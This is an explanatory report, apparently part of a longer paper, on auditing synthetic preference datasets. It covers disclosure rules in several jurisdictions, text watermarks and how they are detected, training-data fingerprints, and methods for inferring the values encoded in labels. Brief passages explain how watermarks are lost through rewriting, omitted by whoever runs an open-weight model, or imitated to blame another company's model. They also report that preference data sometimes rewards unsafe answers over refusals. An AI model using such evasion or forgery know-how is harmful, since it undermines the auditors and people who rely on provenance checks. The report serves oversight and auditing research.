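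The federal commitments are voluntary. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 under an accord they signed at the White House in September (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. Those standards could require a generation record, but agreeing to hire an auditor does not by itself give the auditor access to that record.

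### China's rules on training data and labelling

China gives its regulators more access to training data than California does, but does not require a comparable public summary. The main rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 7 requires developers to use data and foundation models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property and personal information, and improve the accuracy and diversity of their training data.

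Article 8 requires developers to write clear and workable labelling rules, assess the quality of the labels, check a sample for accuracy and train labellers. If regulators ask during an inspection, developers must explain under Article 19 the source, size and type of their training data, their labelling rules and how their algorithms work. A constitution given to a judge model serves as a set of labelling rules, so regulators could reasonably request it. But the Measures date from 2023 and contain no separate provision for labels or training text produced by AI.

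*Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service* (2024), a technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, requires developers to keep collection records for data they gather themselves, which includes data they produce. It also bars sources in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. The committee's work led to three national standards that took effect in November 2025: GB/T 45654 on generative AI services, GB/T 45652 on training data and GB/T 45674 on data annotation. The "T" means they are recommended rather than mandatory.

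The 5% limit is hard to apply to preference data about risky requests, because a pair may include a harmful answer so that the model learns to avoid it. The example dataset's 40,000 final pairs contain 80,000 answers. If the generator counted as a source, more than 4,000 harmful answers would exceed the limit on a literal reading, even if each was the rejected answer in its pair.

The 2024 document also requires a human reviewer to approve every safety label, but only a sample of the labels about ordinary usefulness. In the example, employees checked only 500 of the 40,000 labels. Reviewing all of them at one minute each would take about 667 hours. The requirements are written for human labellers, so a developer could argue that they do not apply to a judge model, which would exempt its labels from human review even though no person had made them.

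China's *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) require visible labels in many cases, and hidden metadata that includes the provider's name or code. These marks could help a developer recognise synthetic material collected from elsewhere. However, the rules target content that services provide to users or that circulates online, and text usually loses its file's metadata when copied into a dataset.

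China's Cyberspace Administration addressed synthetic data more directly in draft rules on AI services that imitate human personalities, published for comment in December 2025. The draft would require developers to assess the safety of the synthetic data they use to train models.

### The example dataset under each regime

The table compares the public statement California requires with what Chinese regulators could learn under Article 19 about the dataset built from 50,000 prompts.

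| Fact about the dataset | California's public statement | Request by Chinese regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Models wrote the answers | Only that the system used synthetic data | Probably, as part of the data's source |
| Model G was the generator and Model J the judge | No | Probably G; J if regulators ask how the labels were made |
| The judge followed version 3 of the constitution | No | Yes, if the constitution counts as labelling rules |
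| The judge contradicted itself on 12% of pairs | No | Possibly, as evidence of label quality |
| A quality filter removed 4,000 pairs | That the developer filtered data, and why | Possibly, if they ask about processing |
| Refusals fell from 20% to 14.5% of winning answers | No | Only if they request the discarded pairs or the counts |

California's statement would reveal even less in practice, because a developer can describe all its datasets together. The developer would count the 40,000 pairs in a total such as OpenAI's "trillions of tokens" and cover the filter with a general remark about improving quality. The EU form would at least name Model J, though not its role as judge.

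An Illinois auditor might learn about the fall in refusals if the developer relied on refusal training in its safety framework and had kept the discarded pairs. New York does not require developers to mention the fall in their safety frameworks, and auditors hired under the White House accord would need access that the companies' promise does not guarantee. Chinese regulators have the clearest power to ask for the judge's instructions, but neither they nor the developer has to publish the questions and answers.

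## Using watermarks to tell which model wrote the data

Filings and datasheets identify the model that wrote the data only when the developer names it. A watermark can provide evidence from the text itself. It is a statistical pattern that software adds while a model writes, and anyone with the right key can test for it later. A signed manifest can show that a file has not changed, but a watermark stays in the text when somebody copies that text into another dataset.

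### How a token watermark works

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced a scheme that much later work builds on. A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each from a vocabulary of 50,000 or more. Before each choice, the software combines a secret key with the previous token and uses the result to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then raises the scores of the green tokens, so the model chooses them more often. The split changes with the previous token, so the text as a whole does not overuse any particular word.

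When one continuation is almost certain, such as "Obama" after "Barack", the boost rarely changes the model's choice. This protects the quality of the text but leaves little of the watermark in predictable passages.

The detector does not need the model. It uses the key to recreate the green list at each position, counts the green tokens and compares the count with chance:

$$z = \frac{s - \gamma T}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)T}}$$

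Here $s$ is the number of green tokens, $T$ is the length of the text in tokens and $\gamma$ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. Suppose a 200-token answer contains 130 green tokens and $\gamma$ is 0.5. Chance alone would give about 100, with a standard deviation of 7.1, so $z$ is 30 divided by 7.1, or about 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues count a $z$ above 4 as a detection. In theory, text without the watermark exceeds 4 about three times in 100,000. At that threshold, they detected 98.4% of the 200-token passages that a small model wrote with the watermark. Most of the passages they missed were predictable.

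Short answers are harder to identify. A 200-token answer needs 129 green tokens (65%) to exceed the threshold, but a 50-token refusal needs 40 (80%). Refusals also tend to use stock phrases, in which the watermark can change few words. An auditor who tested answers one by one would probably miss refusals more often than long answers, and so underestimate how many refusals came from the watermarked model.

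Testing many answers together can reveal a watermark even when no single answer looks suspicious. For example, if 52% of the tokens in a 20,000-token sample are green, $z$ is 5.7. The auditor should count each repeated phrase only once, because the key gives it the same result every time, and a common phrase that happened to be green could otherwise cause a false alarm.

False positives also add up across a dataset. Testing each of the 80,000 answers in the example dataset at a threshold of 4 would produce two or three false positives even if none had a watermark. The real number could be higher. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) reports false-positive rates of 11.2%, 6.8% and 2.4% for this test at three looser thresholds, each above the theoretical rate.

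### SynthID-Text and the models that use it

Boosting green tokens slightly distorts a model's choice of words. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's SynthID-Text, which can avoid this by holding a tournament among candidate tokens. In a three-round version, the software draws eight candidates using the model's normal probabilities, with repeats allowed. The key and the last four tokens determine whether each candidate scores 0 or 1 in each round. Candidates compete in pairs, the higher score wins, and the software breaks ties at random. The last candidate left becomes the next token.

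The detector averages these scores over the whole text, and watermarked text tends to score higher. With two candidates per match, the watermark doesn't change each token's probability when averaged over the random scores. The method needs a model that has several plausible words to choose from. Dathathri and colleagues note that training on human feedback can make a model's output more predictable, so a generator that has had preference training may be harder to watermark.

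Google began watermarking text in the Gemini app and website in 2024, and its team found no loss of quality when it compared user ratings across nearly 20 million responses. It was unclear for longer whether text from the Gemini API was also watermarked. In *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, someone first replied that it was not, then checked with the team and confirmed that it was. According to a later reply, there is no public tool for detecting the watermark.

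Claude uses a version of the same method, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 supported models and states that the watermark also covers text generated through its API and cloud partners, which developers are likely to use to produce training data. The detector is in private preview for groups such as regulators and independent researchers.

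For six older Claude models, the watermark may be missing if the user changes the temperature or certain other sampling settings. Pipelines that produce preference data often change these settings. CuratorKIT, for example, can generate the rejected answer at a higher temperature than the preferred one, so a pair from Claude Opus 4.6 might have a reliable watermark in only one answer.

A positive result also gives only limited information about a text's origin. Anthropic says its key can only estimate how likely it is that Claude wrote part of a text. The result does not show which Claude release was involved or whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, objects that the watermark can flag text that Claude only proofread, although Anthropic expects that light corrections will often leave too little to detect. If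 Claude substantially revised another model's answer, the test could identify Claude but fail to identify the model that wrote the original.

OpenAI is less advanced, and in August 2026 it described extending its marks to text as a goal. Open-weight models pose a different problem, because whoever runs the model controls how it chooses tokens and can leave the watermark out. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) found that a model can learn to produce watermarked text without special software, but can lose this ability after further training on normal text. An auditor therefore cannot count on finding a watermark in answers from open-weight models, such as the Qwen 3 models used for some of Olmo 3's pairs.

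A developer that runs its own generator can tell its releases apart by giving each one a separate watermark key and storing the keys with the generation record. If an answer scored highly only under the March release's key, that would suggest the March release wrote it. An outside auditor would still need the developer to share the keys or run the test.

Rewriting, translation and heavy editing weaken detection, so a negative result does not show that a model had no part in the text. A positive result is not conclusive either. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* warns that someone could imitate a company's watermark to make damaging text appear to come from the company's model.

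### Whether EU law requires watermarks in training data

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output, including text, in a form that software can read. Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2026) reports that the Commission published final guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July and that the article's duties took effect on 2 August. Systems already on the market have a transition period.

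The duty probably does not apply to text that a developer generates with an unreleased model for its own training, because Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development work on a model before its release. It is less clear whether the duty applies when a company uses a model already on sale to write training data for the next one, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra. The company could argue that the text is part of developing the new model and never reaches the public.

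A separate duty to tell readers about AI-generated text is even narrower. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the duty generally covers only published text that informs the public about certain topics of public interest. It would cover few preference datasets, even if the developer released them.

For now, whether text is watermarked depends more on the provider's technical choices than on the scope of the law. Anthropic watermarks text from supported Claude models worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the watermark by region. A developer who buys answers from Claude should therefore receive watermarked text, even if it only wants the answers for training. Anthropic does not mention its own training pipelines in its list of covered products.

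### Traces in models trained on watermarked text

A watermark can also help when the dataset is secret, because training on watermarked text can leave a trace in the new model. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 Chat write 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens. They used the green-list method, which put a quarter of the vocabulary on the list and used the previous two tokens to determine each split. They mixed watermarked and ordinary pairs in six proportions, from 0% to 100% watermarked, and trained a copy of the older Llama 1 on each mixture.

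The usual detector works poorly on the trained model's answers, because the model has learned to favour green tokens only after sequences it saw during training, and these may seldom appear in a new answer. Sander and colleagues therefore fed watermarked text into the model and checked whether its prediction for each next token was green. A tester who can only read the model's answers can prompt it with instructions similar to those in the training data and score only the tokens that follow sequences likely to have appeared there.

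The table gives the share of training data that was watermarked when the researchers found a trace, along with the p-value. The p-value is the chance of a result at least as strong if the model had never seen the watermarked text.

| Access to the trained model | Tester kept the text it had supplied | Tester did not know which text the trainer used |
|---|---|---|
| Full access to its predictions | 1% watermarked, p below 10⁻³⁰ | 5% watermarked, p below 10⁻⁵ |
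| Answers only | 1% watermarked, p below 10⁻¹⁰ | 10% watermarked, p below 10⁻⁵ |

The answers-only tests scored about 600,000 tokens, which would take answers to roughly 10,000 questions. They also needed strict rules against counting repeated sequences, because a model can copy green tokens from a watermarked prompt. Without these rules, the average p-value for models that had never trained on watermarked text fell below 10⁻³⁰.

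The watermark had little effect on the trained model's ability. The model's average score on four benchmarks was 15.8 with no watermarked data and 15.7 when all the data was watermarked. But these benchmarks covered knowledge, mathematics and code, so they did not measure whether the model had become more likely to refuse or flatter.

The watermark is much easier to detect when each split depends on fewer previous tokens. In a separate test with fully watermarked data, the p-value was about 10⁻⁴⁴ when the split depended on one previous token, 10⁻¹⁰ with two, and only about 0.04 with four. Detection weakens because longer sequences repeat less often in training. Dathathri and colleagues also used four in their SynthID-Text experiments, so the strongest results from Sander and colleagues may not carry over to models trained on text from Gemini or Claude.

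*Leave No TRACE* (2025) offers a partial answer with a test that needs only a model's outputs and builds on SynthID-Text's scores. During fine-tuning, a model learns most where several next words are plausible, so the test ignores tokens that a second model predicts easily and checks the rest for the watermark.

Other follow-up work marks existing text. In both *STAMP Your Content* (2025) and *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025), a model rephrases a document and adds a watermark as it writes. An owner could mark human-written data this way before sharing it. With preference data, the developer would need to rephrase the answers before the judge compares them, because otherwise the label would refer to the old wording. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* also found that the test for a trace in a trained model has a known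 error rate only when the watermark acts on individual tokens.

Later training can weaken the trace. When Sander and colleagues trained a model on 10% watermarked data and then on human-written conversations, the p-value rose from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. That is still strong evidence, but a commercial model may go through several more stages of training, and the watermarked text may be a much smaller share of the total.

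### Fingerprints that need no planted mark

Many datasets have no watermark, and nobody can add one to copies that have already spread. *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's output with a dataset's usual subjects and vocabulary to test whether the model was trained on that dataset.

The method starts with prompts that have almost no content, so that the model falls back on what it learned in training. It turns the replies into more varied prompts and collects about 2,000 outputs. A score between 0 and 1 measures how closely the outputs match a sample of the owner's data in both meaning and wording. The method reports a match only if the lower end of the score's 95% confidence interval is above 0.5.

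Huang and colleagues trained three open-weight models on medical or legal text, usually 7,000 items at a time. They compared each model with its real source and with a similar but independent one, such as court rulings from Delaware and Arizona. In some tests, the trainer had tried to disguise the source. The method identified the real source 95.62% of the time and wrongly reported a match 4.38% of the time. The method also worked on GPT-4.1 nano, a commercial model, after the team trained it on 3,000 medical items.

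An error rate of 4.38% is too high to support a serious accusation without other evidence. Among 1,000 models that had never used the data, the method would wrongly flag about 44, while a watermark test with a p-value cutoff of 10⁻⁵ should flag almost none. Huang and colleagues also chose their thresholds after seeing how these datasets scored, so the method might do worse on new ones.

The method indicates whether a model trained on a known dataset but, unlike a watermark test, does not identify the model that wrote that dataset. Two preference datasets from the same generator could be hard to distinguish, since they might share far more vocabulary than rulings from two states do.

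Detectors that look for typical AI phrasing can work without a watermark or a reference dataset, but Dathathri and colleagues note that they perform inconsistently and may wrongly flag text by non-native speakers more often. If the suspected generator's outputs were saved, searching them for a match is simpler. The gateway log described earlier would allow this.

### Watermarks in preference pairs

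In a preference pair, the answers can carry a watermark, but the label is too short to hold much of one. If the judge replies with a single "A" or "B" and half the vocabulary is green, the highest possible value of $z$ is 1. Combining 100,000 judgements may not help. If every prompt to the judge ends with the same words, a key that depends only on the last few tokens favours the same letter each time, so the detector should count the repeated results only once. A watermark strong enough to detect in the labels would have to change some of the verdicts.

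The finished dataset usually records only which answer won, not the judge's reply. EU rules don't solve this problem because they make an exception for "very short text", according to the Australian technology magazine Information Age.

The example dataset may contain no watermark. Model G, which wrote the answers, is unreleased and may not have one, and Model J, which may have one, only chose between them. A developer who wants the judge to be identifiable could ask it to explain each decision and then save the explanations, as Cui and colleagues did with GPT-4's reasons in UltraFeedback. A paragraph of reasoning is long enough to carry a watermark, although only the generation record can connect the explanation to the label.

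Watermarking could also affect what a model learns from the pairs, because DPO can reinforce any consistent difference between winning and losing answers. Suppose each answer has 200 tokens and a watermark raises the number of green tokens from 100 to 130.

| Answers with the watermark | Green tokens in winner and loser | Expected effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 130 and 130 | The effects mostly cancel out |
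| Winner only | 130 and 100 | The model learns to favour green tokens |
| Loser only | 100 and 130 | The model learns to avoid green tokens |

These expectations follow from the formula for DPO, and no published experiment appears to have tested them. If these expectations are right, then when both answers have the watermark, an auditor would find a trace less easily than the results from Sander and colleagues suggest. If only the losing answers had it, the standard test would miss the trace because it checks for an excess of green tokens, not a shortage. Pairs with only one watermarked answer could easily arise when two models write the answers or when a second model revises the winner.

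The nearest experimental evidence concerns the generator. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) found that adding a watermark often made models too cautious or too permissive, and that generating two to four candidate answers and selecting among them corrected this. Google's user ratings showed no loss of quality from SynthID-Text, but ratings of ordinary answers are a poor test of how a model handles risky requests. If a watermark made Model G refuse more often, it would change the mix of answers that reached the judge. The generation record should therefore include whether the watermark was on, which method it used and which answers it covered.

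Even a perfect watermark would identify only the model that wrote the text. If someone reversed all 40,000 labels in the example dataset, every answer would keep its watermark and a test of the text would give the same result. But a model trained on the reversed pairs would learn to prefer the answers that the judge had rejected. The watermark would also not reveal a trait that passed unseen from the generator to the trained model.

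## Working out which values a preference dataset encodes

An auditor who wants to know what a preference dataset teaches has to study its labels, which record choices but not the reasons for them. In the earlier wifi example, judges with different priorities could have chosen the same answer. With thousands of pairs, the auditor might be able to tell such judges apart, because a judge who cared only about a firm tone would sometimes choose a firm answer that ignored privacy.

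Few people could carefully compare 40,000 pairs of answers, so researchers have turned to software. One approach has a language model propose written principles, then tests how well they predict which answer was preferred. Another measures how the two answers in each pair differ, then checks which differences correlate with being preferred.

### Inverse Constitutional AI

A developer who uses a constitution starts with principles and produces labels. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses this with a five-step method that starts with existing labels and looks for a short list of principles that would reproduce them.

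1. Propose: a language model reads one pair at a time, with the winner marked, and suggests short rules that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The researchers used two prompts, one of which asks for rules that favour bad answers, because a single prompt had trouble producing both kinds.
2. Cluster: software converts each rule into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups rules with similar numbers.
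3. Deduplicate: the software keeps one rule from each group, chosen at random.
4. Test: a language model applies each remaining rule to the pairs and votes for one answer, or for neither if the rule is irrelevant. The researchers compare these votes with the labels.
5. Filter: the researchers drop rules that don't help to predict the labels and, by default, rules that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. They rank the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes, and the top few, usually five, become the constitution.

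To score the result, the researchers give a language model the constitution and a set of pairs without their labels, and ask it to pick the winners. Reconstruction accuracy is the share of the original labels that it predicts correctly:

$$RA = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs, $y_i$ is the original label for pair $i$, and $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted label. The bracket is 1 when the two match and 0 otherwise. Random guessing scores about 50%.

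### Tests on artificial and human data

The clearest test uses labels whose reasons are already known. Findeis and colleagues built three artificial datasets, each based on three rules with ten pairs per rule. One set of rules was arbitrary: prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon ice cream to raspberry. They ran the method six times on each dataset with GPT-3.5 Turbo and, for comparison, had the same model pick the better answer without a constitution.

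| Rules behind the labels | Accuracy with no constitution | Accuracy with the recovered constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary tastes | 38% | 87% |
| Prefer truthful, helpful and polite answers | 100% | 92% |
| The same three rules reversed | 0% | 84% |

The recovered principles were often close to the real ones. Much of the accuracy came from testing and filtering the proposed rules, since picking them at random cut accuracy on the arbitrary tastes to 52%. But the test was easy, because each pair illustrated a single rule, so no pair required weighing one rule against another, and the researchers scored each constitution on the same 30 pairs that had produced it.

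In the middle row, a model with no constitution scored 100% because it already preferred truthful, helpful and polite answers, so a high score there doesn't show whether the recovered principles are right. The same problem arises with human labels. On AlpacaEval, a set of human judgements about how well models follow instructions, the researchers extracted principles from 65 pairs and tested them on 65 others. GPT-4o scored 68% with the constitution and 73% without it. When they reversed all the labels, it scored 66% with a constitution and 27% without. An auditor who reports reconstruction accuracy should therefore also report the score without a constitution.

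A low score can be misleading too. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored only 39% on the reversed labels, while GPT-4o scored 66% with the same constitutions. The principles were usable, but the weaker model didn't follow them when they conflicted with its own preferences.

On larger human datasets, the method found stylistic preferences as readily as moral values. Findeis and colleagues tested rules on 7,490 pairs from PRISM, in which people from many countries judged conversations about contentious topics. A rule favouring numbered lists matched the human choice in 72% of the pairs it applied to, but it applied to only 18% of all pairs. A rule favouring "overly lengthy" answers applied to 97% of pairs and was right in 58% of those. Over 1,000 pairs, the list rule would be right 76 more times than it was wrong, and the length rule 149 more times. A weak preference that applies to almost every pair can therefore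 account for more of a dataset than a strong one that seldom applies.

The method can also recover something closer to a value. Every run on 100 of Anthropic's older human-labelled harmlessness pairs produced a principle against promoting illegal actions.

A principle's absence from a constitution is harder to interpret than its presence. In six runs on AlpacaEval, each with a different random sample, only three of the constitutions included principles favouring long or redundant answers. An auditor who ran the method once could easily have missed this preference. Findeis and colleagues warn against treating a constitution with no harmful principles as evidence that the dataset is free of them.

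### Finding preferences with a sparse autoencoder

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) starts from the answers instead of asking a model to guess at reasons. Software converts each answer in a pair into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning, then subtracts one set from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to rebuild this difference using only about four of 32 features for each pair. This restriction pushes each feature towards a single recognisable difference, such as whether an answer uses emojis.

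The network's features come without labels, so a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description of it. A second model uses that description to mark which answer in each of 300 other pairs shows the feature more. The researchers keep the description only if these marks match the network's values for that feature well enough. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning when length is held constant.

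The labels are not used until that last step, so the features also show what a dataset can measure. If both answers to every risky request were refusals, no judge's labels could teach a model when to refuse. What a dataset can measure therefore depends heavily on how developers generate the answers. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. The answers in another dataset, Community Alignment, came from one model with a prompt asking for diverse values, and they differ more in what they recommend.

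Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets and found that some encode opposite preferences. In data from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public website where users compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In Anthropic's older data, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered that chance by 14 points. A developer who mixed the two datasets would both reward and penalise refusals.

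In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability won 34 points less often. The annotators probably rejected these answers because they strayed from the question. For example, one person asked for outfit ideas for a formal event and got advice about renting clothes to be eco-friendly. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A model trained on their choices could still learn to avoid sustainability when it is relevant.

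The researchers tested how well their features predicted the preference labels, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The features averaged 0.672, against 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data, so they captured about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. Some Community Alignment annotators had also written reasons for their choices, and the method had not used these reasons. At least one of a pair's active features matched the written reason 60% of the time, compared with 33% for features chosen at random. Three outside researchers reviewed 47 features that predicted the labels and found all 47 clear and 41 helpful.

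The most convincing check showed that the refusal feature had identified labels that affected what a model learned. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 LMArena pairs in which the feature was strongest, typically ones where a user had chosen an unsafe answer over a refusal. A reward model trained on the original data got 9% of the questions right on a safety test where guessing would get 25%. A model trained on the data with reversed labels got 46%, with no clear loss on other tests.

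In the team's own comparison, 43 of its method's top 50 features helped predict the labels, compared with 28 of 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI, which missed LMArena users' preference for unsafe answers. The sparse autoencoder misses some preferences too. The team removed questions with objectively correct answers because the numbers that represent an answer's meaning are unlikely to capture whether it is correct. The features captured only 30% of what a reward model learned from Anthropic's older data, which is the most similar of the main datasets to pairs about risky requests. Methods that work from the text also can't find traits that the text doesn't express.

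### Whether the principles determine the labels

A list of principles doesn't determine what to do when two of them conflict. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) studied how much this matters. They divided the work into three tasks: proposing principles, applying each principle to each pair, and combining the results into one label. They paired each of three datasets (AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena) with each of six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-5.4 mini, for 18 combinations. Each constitution had up to 30 principles.

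They also tried to improve the principles by testing each proposed one on a small sample and discarding the weak ones. For middling principles, they showed a model some pairs on which the principle succeeded and some on which it failed, and asked for a better version. The original method had produced principles such as preferring more specific hashtags. The refined ones tended to be broader and to include exceptions, such as preferring concrete details unless the user wants a short answer.

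| Result on pairs not used to find the principles | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when a model reads the whole constitution and picks a winner | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Accuracy when each principle gets one vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Agreement between those two ways of choosing | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Agreement between different models applying the same principle | 72.2% | 73.0% |

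The best of these accuracies is only about 15 points above guessing, which leaves about a third of the labels wrong. The one-point gain from refinement is smaller than the uncertainty of about two points on each figure. Refinement helped the voting method more. Clifford and colleagues suggest that a model reading vague principles fills the gaps with its own preferences, which a count of votes cannot do. If so, some of the original constitutions' accuracy came from the model that read them.

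The two ways of choosing agree on 73% of pairs, whereas two methods with those accuracies would agree on only about 53% if their mistakes were unrelated. But at that rate, they would still label about 10,600 of the example dataset's 40,000 pairs differently, even though both use the same written principles. Refinement would reduce this to about 8,600.

Different models also interpret the same principle differently. When two models both judged that a principle applied to a pair, they chose the same answer 72% or 73% of the time, while a single model repeating the task agreed with itself 81% of the time. Roughly two thirds of the disagreement between models would therefore have occurred with one model, and the rest reflects differences in how they interpret the words. Agreement was about 80% between GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3.1 and about 65% between the two weakest models, so an auditor with stronger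 models may get higher agreement than the averages.

Decision trees, which are chains of simple questions that anyone can follow, did worse than the model they replaced for combining the principles, at 58.0% with the original principles and 62.3% with refined ones. Clifford and colleagues offer a mathematical reason. Any tree that exactly reproduces a majority vote among $d$ principles, where $d$ is odd, needs at least $2^{(d-1)/2}$ endpoints, which is 16,384 for 29 principles. A tree small enough to read will tend to rely on a few principles in a fixed order, even if the judge was weighing many at once.

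The researchers suggest using the disagreements to choose which pairs people should read. If a pair's predicted label changes when a different model applies the principles, the constitution doesn't determine the label, and someone should review the pair before training. The researchers estimate the model calls for all their published results cost about $250, so an auditor can afford to repeat an analysis with several models.

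### Different principles that fit the same labels

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, the safer answer is also the shorter one in 900 of them, and the judge always chooses the safer answer.

| Pairs | "Prefer the safer answer" | "Prefer the shorter answer" |
|---|---|---|
| 900 in which the safer answer is shorter | 900 correct | 900 correct |
| 100 in which the safer answer is longer | 100 correct | 0 correct |
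| Reconstruction accuracy | 100% | 90% |

The judge never considered length, yet the length rule scores 90%. The two rules disagree on only 100 pairs, and someone who read ten pairs at random would have a 35% chance of seeing none of them. With real data, even the right rule may not score 100%. If the judge made random mistakes on a tenth of the pairs, the safety rule would score about 90% and the length rule about 82%, far above the 65% that Clifford and colleagues achieved on human data. An auditor who had thought only of the length rule could publish that 82% as a success.

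*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) points out that answers usually differ in many ways at once, so it is generally unclear which difference drove a choice. Clifford and colleagues found an example in PRISM. The principles DeepSeek v3.1 proposed favoured understanding the user's concerns and attending to relationships, while those from GPT-4o mini favoured inviting the user to say more and giving practical advice about cash flow. The two constitutions describe rather different judges, but they scored 65.7% and 66.0% on the same data.

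An auditor can tell two rules apart only by comparing them on the pairs where they disagree. In the example, the safety rule correctly predicts the label for all 100 of those pairs, and the length rule predicts none. A 60–40 split would suggest that the judge was weighing both, or following a third rule that overlaps with each. If a dataset has no such pairs, an auditor can't tell from its labels which rule the judge followed, however many labels it has.

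For some purposes the auditor doesn't need to settle why the judge chose as it did. "Prefer the shorter answer" accurately describes 90% of the pairs, even though the judge chose for a different reason, and a model trained on them could become terse as well as safe. Findeis and colleagues similarly note that a model may learn a harmful principle that fits the labels well, even if no annotator had it in mind.

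### When an AI model made the labels

Unlike most human data, synthetic data has a written statement of what the judge was supposed to reward. If the developer discloses this constitution, the auditor can skip the proposal step and test the stated principles. For the example dataset, the auditor would check how often the labels follow version 3 of the constitution, then look for patterns in the pairs whose labels don't.

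Running Model J again under version 3 would be a poor test of whether the constitution explains the labels. Model J would probably reproduce most of its own labels, including any that came from a bias toward long answers, so the score would measure its consistency. A different model avoids that problem but may interpret the principles differently, so a gap of 20 points between its choices and Model J's would not by itself show that Model J had departed from the constitution. Running Model J on altered pairs is more informative, for instance after padding the safer answer until it is the longer one. Auditors can seldom do this with human annotators, who are usually no longer available.

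The judge's biases also affect the labels. Findeis and colleagues list three from earlier research: AI judges tend to favour the answer they see first, longer answers, and answers that resemble their own writing. A constitution is unlikely to contain these preferences, but training treats them the same way as the principles the developer wrote, so for an auditor's purposes both are among the values in the dataset.

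Each habit leaves different evidence. A preference for length is easy to detect in the text, but an auditor using the sparse autoencoder should also run the analysis without controlling for length, because that control is meant to remove the preference. A preference for the judge's own style is easy to mistake for a preference for a feature such as bold headings. To separate the two, the auditor needs to know which model wrote each answer. Cui and colleagues recorded this for UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 graded some of its own answers.

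The text of the answers doesn't show whether a judge prefers a position. If the developer in the example had judged each of the 50,000 pairs only once, in random order, position would have decided the 6,000 labels on which Model J's verdicts conflicted. Even a perfect account of the judge's principles would then have matched only about half of those labels, limiting its overall accuracy to 94%. The auditor would see unexplained noise unless the generation record included the order of the answers.

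Most of the evidence in this area comes from human labels, but one study, *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), compared human and AI labels directly. It used about 10,000 pairs of answers from the MultiPref dataset, each labelled by two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait. The study then measured how strongly each group's choices favoured the trait, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the answer with more of the trait always won.

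| Trait | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30 and 0.32 | 0.37 and 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22 and 0.23 | 0.25 and 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More formal language | 0.10 and 0.11 | 0.12 and 0.13 | 0.17 |
| More bold and italic text | 0.16 and 0.15 | 0.16 and 0.17 | 0.21 |

If one answer in every pair were more verbose, a score of 0.38 would mean that the more verbose answer won 69% of the time, and a score of 0.30 would mean 65%. GPT-4 Turbo's preferences were similar to the people's but somewhat stronger, though on verbosity it barely differed from the non-experts. The researchers suggest that AI judges may follow simpler rules than people. Some of the difference could also arise because a model marked the traits, and two models may agree on what counts as formal more than a model and a person do.

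Movva and colleagues provide a second piece of evidence, since their seven datasets included the Tülu 3 mixture, which GPT-4o rated. Coherent, fluent answers won 43 points more often, and answers that addressed the prompt directly won 41 points more often. Short, minimal answers won 34 points less often, even with length held constant. Answers that broke content guidelines instead of refusing won about 10 points more often, though this smaller effect is less certain. Fluent text probably had such a large advantage because some losing answers were barely readable. If so, the advantage reflects the choice of generators more than GPT-4o's values.

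Accuracy may well be higher on synthetic data than the 65% found on human data. Many people with different tastes labelled Chatbot Arena and PRISM, so no single list of principles could match all their preferences. One judge with one prompt should be more predictable. But a long constitution full of exceptions may not reduce to 30 short rules. The figures for agreement between models are more likely to carry over to synthetic data, because they depend on how models apply principles, not on who made the labels.

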